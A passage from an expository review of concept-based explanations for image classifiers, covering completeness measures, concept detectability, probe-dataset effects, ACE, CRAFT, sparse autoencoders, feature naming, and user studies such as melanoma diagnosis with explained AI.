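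An answer of "partly" shows at most that something may be missing, not what it is, and the same is true of ICON's unexplained share.

### When the vocabulary lacks what the network uses

People tend to test the concepts they expect to matter. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues found that InceptionV3's most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They looked through 50 training pictures of basketball and saw a jersey in 48. An investigator who had collected examples only of balls and hoops would have missed this.

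Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure of how much a set of concepts leaves out. They compute a score for each concept at each position in the image, train a small network to rebuild the layer's activations from these scores alone, and pass the result to the original head. The *completeness* of the set is

completeness = (a_c − a_r) / (a_f − a_r)

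where a_c is the best accuracy the head can reach with the rebuilt activations, a_f is the original network's accuracy, and a_r is the accuracy of guessing. Suppose a network recognises 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy, and guessing gives 2%. If the rebuilt activations allow 68%, the completeness is 66/88 = 0.75.

Completeness does not measure the share of relevant concepts that the vocabulary contains. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that answers "yes" when an odd number of concepts is present. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, leaving out one makes the answer unpredictable, so a vocabulary with nine of ten concepts would have a completeness of 0, and one with all ten would have a completeness of 1.

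High completeness is also weak evidence that the named concepts matter. The concept scores can contain information beyond the concepts themselves, as with leakage in bottleneck models, and the small network can use that extra information. Yeh and colleagues add that if discovered concepts are highly complete but make no sense to people, the classifier may rely on things that are hard to explain.

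### When the network cannot represent the concepts

A vocabulary may also contain concepts that the network detects badly. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18. They compared how well these classifiers detected the concepts with how well trained models recognised the classes the concepts are supposed to explain.

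Their measure averaged precision, the share of flagged pictures that show the concept, over all thresholds. Because some concepts are more common than others, they calculated it as if every concept were as rare as a class.

| Vocabulary and classes | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, 365 kinds of scene | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Bird attributes, 200 species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

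The absolute figures are low partly because of the measure. If a bird attribute appears in one picture out of 200, a detector that finds 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other pictures has a precision of only about 4%. But the classes are scored with the same measure, and their figures are far higher.

Ramaswamy and colleagues then examined the concepts in actual explanations, using a method that splits a class score into a weighted sum of concepts and a remainder. They took the five most important concepts for each of ten scenes. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to detect than the scene itself. For example, "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its concepts were toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

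"Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations" argues that explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" assumes the network first learns to detect toilets, so the explanation can be correct only if toilets are easy to learn. The paper therefore recommends using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes they explain.

That rule may be too strict, because a network can combine weak evidence from several concepts. If three detectors each find their object in 60% of bathrooms and their errors are independent, at least one of them fires in 94% of bathrooms, so a network could recognise bathrooms more reliably than any of the objects it uses. A concept that is hard to read from the last layer may also be easier to read from an earlier one, as McGrath and colleagues found for threats in chess. The result is still a good reason to check each concept with a probe before using it in an explanation.

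The same concern applies to concept lists written by a language model. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) points out that people and language models usually compile such lists without considering the image encoder, which may be unable to tell the concepts apart.

### When concepts occur together in the data

If two concepts usually appear in the same pictures, a method may credit one with the effect of the other, and a CAV may mix the two. Which concepts appear together depends on the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters by explaining one network, a ResNet-18 trained on 365 kinds of scene, with two datasets. They used two parts of Broden, ADE20K (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103 pictures).

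They first fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's answer from the true concept labels, with a penalty that favours short formulas. These were the concepts with the largest weights:

| Scene | With ADE20K | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
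| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |

Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of the ADE20K ones, which may be why "dog" enters the explanation of corn fields. Pascal's bedroom pictures also tend to be close views of a person or an animal on a bed, while those in ADE20K show the whole room.

Network Dissection labeled 123 units with both ADE20K and Pascal, and about half of them received very different labels from the two datasets. (The count is 60 in the main text and 69 in the appendix.) Unit 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. Other labels differed only in wording, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

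A unit that responds to both horses and pool tables could explain such a change. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation for most of the units because only 7 of the 69 had an IoU above 0.04 for both labels. But this check can miss such units when a concept is rare. A unit's mask covers about 0.5% of a dataset's pixels. If horses fill only 0.01%, the unit's IoU for "horse" cannot exceed 0.02, even if its mask covers every horse.

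The CAVs changed even more. For 32 fairly common concepts, the classifiers behind the CAVs detected the concept well, averaging scores of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on Pascal, where 0.5 is chance. Yet the average cosine between a concept's two CAVs, one from each dataset, was only about 0.08, an angle of roughly 85°. For comparison, two random directions in a layer with 512 activations typically have a cosine of around 0.04 in absolute value.

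The two normals can differ widely even if "ceiling" changes the activations in the same way in both datasets, because a classifier's normal also depends on what else varies in the pictures, as the brightness example showed. Comparing the differences of means would help to show whether the concept's effect differs between the datasets.

Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the network's last layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of them on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal, even though it could use all the activations, not just the labelled concepts. They treat these figures as upper limits for any explanation learned from the same images, and advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the training data.

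Nicolson and colleagues found that the concept activation vectors (CAVs) for signs of melanoma depended on which comparison pictures were used, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that many accurate probes relied on the background. For example, if a probe detects "horse" from the pasture in its training pictures, training it on pictures taken in stables will produce a different direction.

### When there are too many concepts for a reader

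One explanation of a "bedroom" prediction in the same study is a weighted sum of 37 concepts, from "bed" (+4.2) to "flower" (−0.1). Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through an online marketplace to find out how many concepts people can handle. Most of them knew little about machine learning.

Each participant saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were present. A program used these marks to compute scores for four possible classes, and the participant then guessed the network's answer. The researchers used only photographs for which correct marks would give the network's answer the highest score. Another group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

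| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Concepts present that people marked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Network's answer predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last row shows how often the marks gave the network's answer the highest score. The differences in this row are small compared with the standard deviation between participants, which was 22 to 30 percentage points, so concepts gave little or no advantage over example pictures.

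The participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, knowing how often each would be correct. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend keeping explanations below 32 concepts.

The evidence for this limit is weak. Predictions were no worse with 32 concepts than with 16, and nobody had to mark more than 32, so the limit is based on the fall in recognition and participants' stated preferences. Developers looking for an error may accept longer explanations than the participants did.

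The limit also applies to a single explanation, not the whole vocabulary, so a large vocabulary is a problem for readers only if the method puts much of it into each explanation. Canizales and colleagues searched vocabularies of up to 300 concepts, but many of their explanations had only one or two.

### Letting the network supply the concepts

Instead of choosing concepts in advance, an investigator can look for groups of similar activations and ask afterwards what they represent. ACE, the method Ghorbani and colleagues used to find the basketball jerseys, works as follows:

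1. Take about 50 pictures of a class and cut each into segments at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 segments.
2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a full picture and record the network's activations for it.
3. Group segments with similar activations, and remove those that fit their group poorly. Each remaining group is a concept.
4. Compute a TCAV score for each group, with its segments as the example pictures.

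Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes. Thirty people had to find the odd picture among six. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% with concepts that people had labelled, so ACE's groups are visually coherent.

The network's predictions also depended on these groups. Removing the five most important concepts made it misclassify over 80% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The researchers also pasted the four most important concepts of a class at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still recognised more than 80% of these images. The network can often recognise such classes from scattered parts, so the arrangement of the parts matters little.

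ACE places each segment in only one group, although a patch of a zebra's flank is both striped and furry. In *CRAFT*, a concept is instead a direction, and a patch can contain several concepts in different amounts. The method takes random crops from all the pictures that the network assigns to a class, including its mistakes, and averages each activation map. It then approximates the table of activations A by a product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

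A ≈ UWᵀ

W contains the concept directions, and U contains the amount of each concept in each crop. For instance, if the directions are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), a crop with activations (3, 4, 2) contains 3 units of the first and 1 unit of the second.

If a concept is hard to understand, the investigator takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and repeats the procedure at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged different patterns. In a test with five crops from one class, people with no computer vision background identified the odd one out 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% of the time for the sub-concepts. Experts improved from 70% to 75%, but that difference could be due to chance.

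To measure a concept's importance, *CRAFT* multiplies the amounts of all the concepts by random numbers between 0 and 1 and records how the class score varies. A concept's *total Sobol index* is the average share of this variation that remains when all the other concepts are held fixed. Unlike a TCAV score, this index includes effects a concept has only in combination with others. When the researchers removed concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster if they ranked the concepts by Sobol index than if they ranked them by TCAV score.

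Such methods can also limit how much they leave out. Kůr and colleagues prove that

incompleteness ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the typical distance between the original activations and those rebuilt from the concepts. The fidelity error is the resulting change in the network's output. Incompleteness is the error that remains when the best possible head predicts the original output from the concepts. It is at most the fidelity error, which is at most L times the reconstruction error, where L is the fastest rate at which the original head's output can change with its input. If the concepts rebuild the activations exactly, incompleteness is therefore zero. The bound is weak when L is large, and it holds whether or not anyone understands the concepts.

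### Sparse autoencoders on vision models

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given input. It learns to rebuild the activations z from these features:

z ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each fᵢ is the strength of a feature, dᵢ is its direction, and b is a constant. *CRAFT* finds a small number of concepts for one class, whereas a sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of features for all classes together.

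Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers. Researchers already knew of units that detect curves at certain angles, with gaps between them. Gorton found features for curves that fill several of these gaps. The autoencoder also split a unit that responded to curves in two very different orientations, mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. A stronger penalty on active features made the third one weaker, which suggests it was partly an artefact of the autoencoder.

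Gorton presents these as examples and does not test how common they are. The examples are consistent with superposition, while results from Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggest that better training can make many units interpretable without an autoencoder. The two findings are compatible because Gorton studied the original network.

Later studies mostly examine vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) compares features with concepts labelled by people. A concept such as "striped belly" may be split between a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies, so the researchers matched each concept with up to three features. They also generated pairs of images that differ in one concept, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether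 the matched features switched on or off accordingly.

Matching several features to a concept worked better than matching one, but every autoencoder still performed well below a linear probe, so the activations contained information about the concepts that the matched features did not capture. Adding features did not always help. With one popular design, the match with bird attributes improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to edited pictures peaked with far fewer and then fell sharply. A larger set of features makes it more likely that one will match a concept by accident, just as a larger vocabulary makes it more likely that a unit will.

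The study also tested three existing quality measures. None reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones or from random activations, so a good score on such a measure is little evidence that the features are concepts.

### Discovered concepts still need names

None of these methods produces a word for a concept. Ghorbani and colleagues asked people to describe ACE's groups in one word, and on average 56% gave the most frequent word or a synonym. For one group, 19 of the 30 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People can therefore agree that the pictures belong together but disagree about what the concept is. If someone turns away from the camera, a classifier that responds to faces would behave differently from one that responds to people.

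*CRAFT* uses concept names that the researchers chose by interpreting image crops. Their network misclassified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, apparently because of the concepts they named "dirt" and "ski pants". The name "ski pants" fits the idea that people shovel snow in winter clothes, but "baggy trousers" or "thick folded cloth" might describe the same crops equally well.

With thousands of features, researchers need to automate the naming. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) lists this as a remaining step for understanding that network as a whole. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tried it on vision transformers:

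1. Divide each picture into a 4 × 4 grid, and have a captioning model describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square.
2. Give a language model these captions for five pictures that strongly activate a feature, together with the feature's strength in each square, and ask for the common concept.
3. Give the language model the captions of ten other pictures and ask it to predict the feature's strength from the concept's name.
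4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual strengths.

The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. In one setting, shuffling the captions reduced the correlation from 0.35 to about 0, so the names contained some information, although many were generic.

A feature with a poor name may still be a good feature, because the language model was given only captions, not the pictures, and the instructions limited the captions to texture, shape and colour. The captioning model thus took the place of the word list. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that the captions lose information. They also found that most measures of feature quality were not strongly correlated with one another or with their naming score.

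*Concepts from Representations* adds a filter to a similar procedure. A multimodal language model describes the pictures in which a concept is strongest, a language model proposes names, and the method discards names that score poorly for the classification task. The filter makes the explanation easier to read, but it may remove a concept that has no good name even if the network depends on it.

### A larger vocabulary or new words?

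Dalal and colleagues favour a vocabulary of about two million classes, arranged in a hierarchy so that a program can generalise from "bed" to "furniture". But the choice of words seems to matter more than the number. When Oikarinen and Weng labelled output units, the 1,000 class names worked far better than 20,000 common words, though for hidden units nobody knows the right words in advance.

The hierarchy also provides fewer usable concepts than its size suggests, because ECII could use only the objects that people had annotated in the photographs and the broader classes above them. If the annotations list only beds and lamps, no hierarchy of objects can supply "vertical edge". Dalal and colleagues later used measurements of texture and shape instead of object names.

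In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that a longer list of existing words will not be enough to understand AI, because people and machines have different concepts. They propose *neologisms*, new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. Each word should be specific enough to be informative and general enough to reuse.

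They also expect new words to reduce confirmation bias. Researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new name such as "sentiment-M" would remind people that the model's concept of sentiment may differ from theirs.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in ordinary words may be able to replace a new word, but they consider this impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house each time, and they could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

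Their experiments show that a language model can learn such a word. They added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model, and trained only the numbers that represent it. When prompted to pick a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always answered 5 or 7, and a new word for "diverse" made its answers much more varied. Another new word captured what Gemma rates as a good answer. However, the researchers still used existing words to explain what that word meant, describing the answers it produced as effusive and rich in language.

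An image classifier has no text input, so a new word could not instruct it in this way and could only be a name that people use for a unit or direction. The evidence on image classifiers supports a weaker claim than Hewitt and colleagues make: ready-made lists often lack the right concept, but ordinary language usually has a phrase for it. For example, Broden has no label for vertical rails or V shapes, but both are easy to describe in words, as are Gorton's curves at particular angles.

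These cases are a biased sample, though, because researchers report the concepts they managed to describe. Concepts with no good description are more likely to end up in polysemantic units, under generic names or in the unexplained variance. The best evidence that a convolutional network can have unfamiliar concepts comes from chess, where grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's concepts from puzzles before anyone had words for them. Example pictures could similarly define a new word for what a unit in an image classifier responds to. To show that people share the word's meaning, an investigator would have to teach it to them with one set of pictures and check whether they can predict the unit's response to another set.

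## Do concept explanations help people?

According to Poeta and colleagues, concept explanations help users to understand a model's reasoning and detect its biases. These are claims about people, so only experiments with people can test them. Suppose a classifier calls every dog-like animal on snow a wolf. A good explanation could affect its user in four ways:

- The user can predict that the classifier will call a husky on snow a wolf.
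- The user recognises that relying on snow is a fault.
- The user makes better decisions with the classifier, for instance by ignoring its answers for snowy pictures.
- The user trusts it less when there is snow.

A bad explanation, such as "pointed ears", might raise the user's trust without helping them in any other way. Studies that measure only trust or satisfaction can't distinguish it from a good explanation.

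### Predicting the classifier's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, developed a test of whether people can predict a classifier:

1. A participant sees five pictures with the classifier's answers. Depending on the group, each picture also comes with an explanation.
2. The participant predicts the classifier's answers for seven new pictures, without explanations.
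3. The participant repeats both steps twice with other pictures.

The *utility* of an explanation is the accuracy of the group that saw it divided by the accuracy of a group that saw none. The explanations must be hidden in the second step, because otherwise an explanation that revealed the answer would get a perfect score.

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and compared six kinds of heat map on three tasks. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. In the third, a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the dog and fox tasks, the classifier was wrong on half the pictures shown, so participants who named the animal correctly would predict its answer only half the time. A control group saw maps of what stands out in a picture,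 which did not depend on the classifier.

*CRAFT* applied the same test to concept explanations, with about 250 new participants in groups of 22 to 32. One group saw the concepts that ACE had found, one saw *CRAFT*'s concepts, and one saw *CRAFT*'s concepts together with maps of where they appeared in each picture. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds:

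| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Unrelated map (control) | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| ACE concepts | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| *CRAFT*, concepts only | 85% | 85% | 53% |
| *CRAFT*, concepts and maps | 94% | 86% | 52% |

*CRAFT* was clearly the most useful explanation for huskies and wolves, with a utility of 94/62, or about 1.5. Much of its lead over Grad-CAM came from combining concepts with their locations, since the concepts alone did only slightly better than Grad-CAM's heat map. For leaves, *CRAFT* was hardly better than the best heat maps. For foxes, no explanation helped, and the groups given concept explanations did worse than the group given no explanation.

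Colin and colleagues had suggested that heat maps fail on foxes because the highlighted regions look alike in both species, so people need to know what the classifier detects there. *CRAFT* was designed to show this, but it failed on foxes too. Either its concepts did not capture what separates the two species, or people could not see the difference in the crops.

The comparison between concepts and heat maps is also weaker than it would be within a single experiment, because the results for heat maps and for no explanation come from the earlier study. Differences between the two sets of participants could account for small gaps, such as those for leaves, but probably not for the increase from 62% to 94%.

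Colin and colleagues also found that the heat maps that scored best on a standard measure of faithfulness were not the most useful to people. The measure removes the pixels that a map marks as important and records how far the class score falls. Faithfulness scores correlated with usefulness only weakly and, if anything, negatively, so testing the network alone can't replace testing with people.

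Other evidence on prediction is scarce. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, lists of concepts gave people little or no advantage over example pictures. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) write in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that people in the TCAV caption experiment almost always judged the network correctly from TCAV scores, but the original paper reports testing people only with heat maps.

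### Noticing a fault

The husky test comes close to testing whether people can find a classifier's faults, because participants had to notice the role of the background to predict the errors. However, nobody asked them whether relying on the background was a mistake. Colin and colleagues describe another experiment, on synthetic pictures, in which people had to identify the features that biased a classifier. Concept explanations didn't help them, and neither did counterfactual explanations, which show how a picture would have to change to get a different answer.

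Romy Müller ran two experiments to test how people react when the explanation itself reveals a fault. Participants judged an AI that supposedly decided whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The AI was simulated, so Müller could choose both its answers and its explanations. Each explanation was a set of other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way, as in ACE or CRAFT.

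Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, gave 33 participants explanations that matched the classified picture to different degrees. For a picture of someone walking on tracks, a precise explanation showed other people walking on tracks. A generalising one showed people doing various things on tracks, which suggests that the AI has learned that being on the tracks is what matters. A third kind showed the same wrong action every time, such as standing. Participants rated the AI lower when explanations generalised than when they were precise, and about as low as when they showed the wrong action, although Müller had expected participants to value the generalising explanations. They did notice when explanations got people's position relative to the tracks wrong.

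Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, then tested a feature that should not matter at all, the background. They showed 59 participants explanations of five pictures each. A feature either matched the classified picture in all five or in only two or three. If the background is the same every time, the AI may depend on it. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity casts doubt on whether an AI will cope with new pictures. They rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100:

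| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants clearly preferred explanations that kept the relevant features the same. Varying the background made only a small, non-significant difference to their ratings, and the difference was the opposite of what we would expect from people looking for a fault. Of the 59 participants, 5 rated the AI at least five points higher when the background varied, 14 rated it at least five points higher when the background stayed the same, and 40 did neither.

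These results suggest that people may overlook a fault even when the explanation reveals it. But a rating of overall performance measures this only indirectly, because some participants may have noticed the constant background and still given a good rating because they agreed with the AI's decision. Asking them what the AI relied on, or how it would judge the same scene elsewhere, would test directly whether they noticed the fault. Müller and Klausing also point out that earlier studies, in which explanations did help people find biases, mostly used features that are easy to isolate, such as a watermark on an X-ray. In the railway pictures, people had to infer the bias from what five whole scenes had in common.

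### Melanoma diagnosis with and without reasons

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, studied how concept explanations affect medical decisions. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect features that dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion. The system diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features, so it is a concept bottleneck model with a fixed rule as its head.

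Each of 116 clinicians, almost all dermatologists, judged 15 pictures of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and reasons. The system gave its reasons by naming the features and outlining where it had found them. At least two weeks passed between phases.

| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
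| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the system's diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on moles. The system's diagnosis significantly improved the clinicians' balanced accuracy, but adding the reasons did not significantly improve it further (p = 0.34). With the reasons, 52 clinicians did better, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. The system alone had a balanced accuracy of 81%, so the clinicians would have done better on average by always following it.

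Confidence and trust rose significantly. Chanda and colleagues report increases of 12% and 18%, but the average scores in the table rose by only about 0.3 and 0.2 points, or roughly 3.5%. We calculated those averages from their published subgroup averages. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each picture, which exaggerate increases from low scores. If one score rises from 2 to 4 (+100%) and another falls from 4 to 2 (−50%), the average percentage change is +25%, although the average score is still 3.

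More trust is an improvement only if people place it in correct answers. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review for the view that trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible. In the melanoma study, clinicians agreed with the system more often when they saw its reasons. Their agreement with its wrong answers also rose by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval (−1.2 to 10.9) includes zero, so it is unclear whether the reasons made them more likely to accept errors. Their trust was almost the same whether the system reported strong evidence for its diagnosis (6.95) or weak evidence (6.96).

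When clinicians and the system both diagnosed melanoma, the clinicians trusted the system somewhat more if its reasons overlapped with those they had given in the first phase (correlation 0.23). Clinicians may therefore find familiar reasons more convincing, although a clinician and the system can give the same reason and both be wrong.

### A follow-up that found better diagnoses

The same group later found a significant gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists judge 16 pictures each while tracking their eye movements. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% when the dermatologists saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw reasons for it (p = 0.013). Among the 25 tracked with a dedicated device, the gain was 2.3 points and not significant.

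The researchers offer several explanations for the difference from the first study. The new classifier was more accurate, the dermatologists did not have to rate their confidence and trust, and they saw only the reason the system was most certain of. The results may also differ less than they seem to, since both are compatible with a true gain of one or two percentage points.

In both studies, everyone saw the same pictures and went through the conditions in the same order, with the reasons always last. Practice with the pictures or the system could therefore account for some of the gain. The dermatologists in the second study also looked at more points on the screen when it showed reasons, even when they agreed with the diagnosis (16.7 fixations on average, compared with 14.2). They may have done better because the reasons were informative, or because any extra text and outlines would have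 made them look longer. Randomizing the order of conditions would control for practice, and adding a group that sees uninformative reasons would test whether the content of the reasons matters.

The new classifier also had separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, whereas the first system derived its diagnosis from the features it listed. The new classifier could therefore diagnose melanoma for reasons that its explanation did not mention. Its explanations may still have helped dermatologists by pointing out features that were present in the skin, even if they did not describe how the network reached its diagnosis.

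### Evidence from other clinics

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found six studies of clinicians using concept explanations and calls their results promising. In the largest prospective study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75% of cases. In another, five gastroenterologists preferred concept explanations to heat maps.

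The review's most direct comparison of heat maps and concept explanations comes from studies of prostate scans. In one study, heat maps did not help ten radiologists find lesions more accurately. In a related study, ten radiologists rated such maps poorly, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. Seven radiologists who used interactive concept explanations reported better understanding and trust, and that study also found positive results for how accurately they scored cancer risk on a standard scale. The review concludes that the type of explanation matters for clinical use. But these were separate small studies with different designs, so differences in the systems or the participants could also explain the results.

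Many new methods have no such evidence yet. For example, *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation (2026)* leaves a formal evaluation by radiologists to future work.

### Plausible explanations and correct ones

Most user studies of new concept methods test whether the concepts make sense to people, which is an easier test than whether the explanations help them. In *ConEx (2026)*, 58 participants matched a highlighted part of a picture to one of five candidate concepts, then named the concepts they recognised. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models (2025)*, 72 people looked for the odd picture in a set and named what the others had in common. These tasks show whether a group of pictures has a recognisable theme, but not whether the classifier uses that theme, because participants would do just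 as well with a coherent group of pictures unrelated to the classifier.

Asking people whether an explanation is correct does not solve this problem. *Concepts from Representations* had volunteers judge whether there was "a clear causal relationship" between an explanation and the prediction, using only pictures that the model had classified correctly. The volunteers could not look inside the model, so they could judge only whether the explanation would be a good reason for a person to give. If a network recognised cars by the road beneath them, volunteers would probably rate "wheels" above "road". The bird experts who ranked CoReX's explanations by usefulness had the same limitation.

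To separate the effect of a correct explanation from that of a merely plausible one, researchers have to vary the explanation while keeping the classifier's answers the same. Colin and colleagues did this with a control group, which is rare, and found that showing unrelated maps changed accuracy by only two to four percentage points. Müller's experiments also varied the explanations, but they used no real network, so the explanations could not be checked against one. A melanoma study could show some dermatologists the features the system used and others equally plausible features that played no part in its diagnosis. If trust rose equally in both groups, the increase would not depend on whether the explanation was true.
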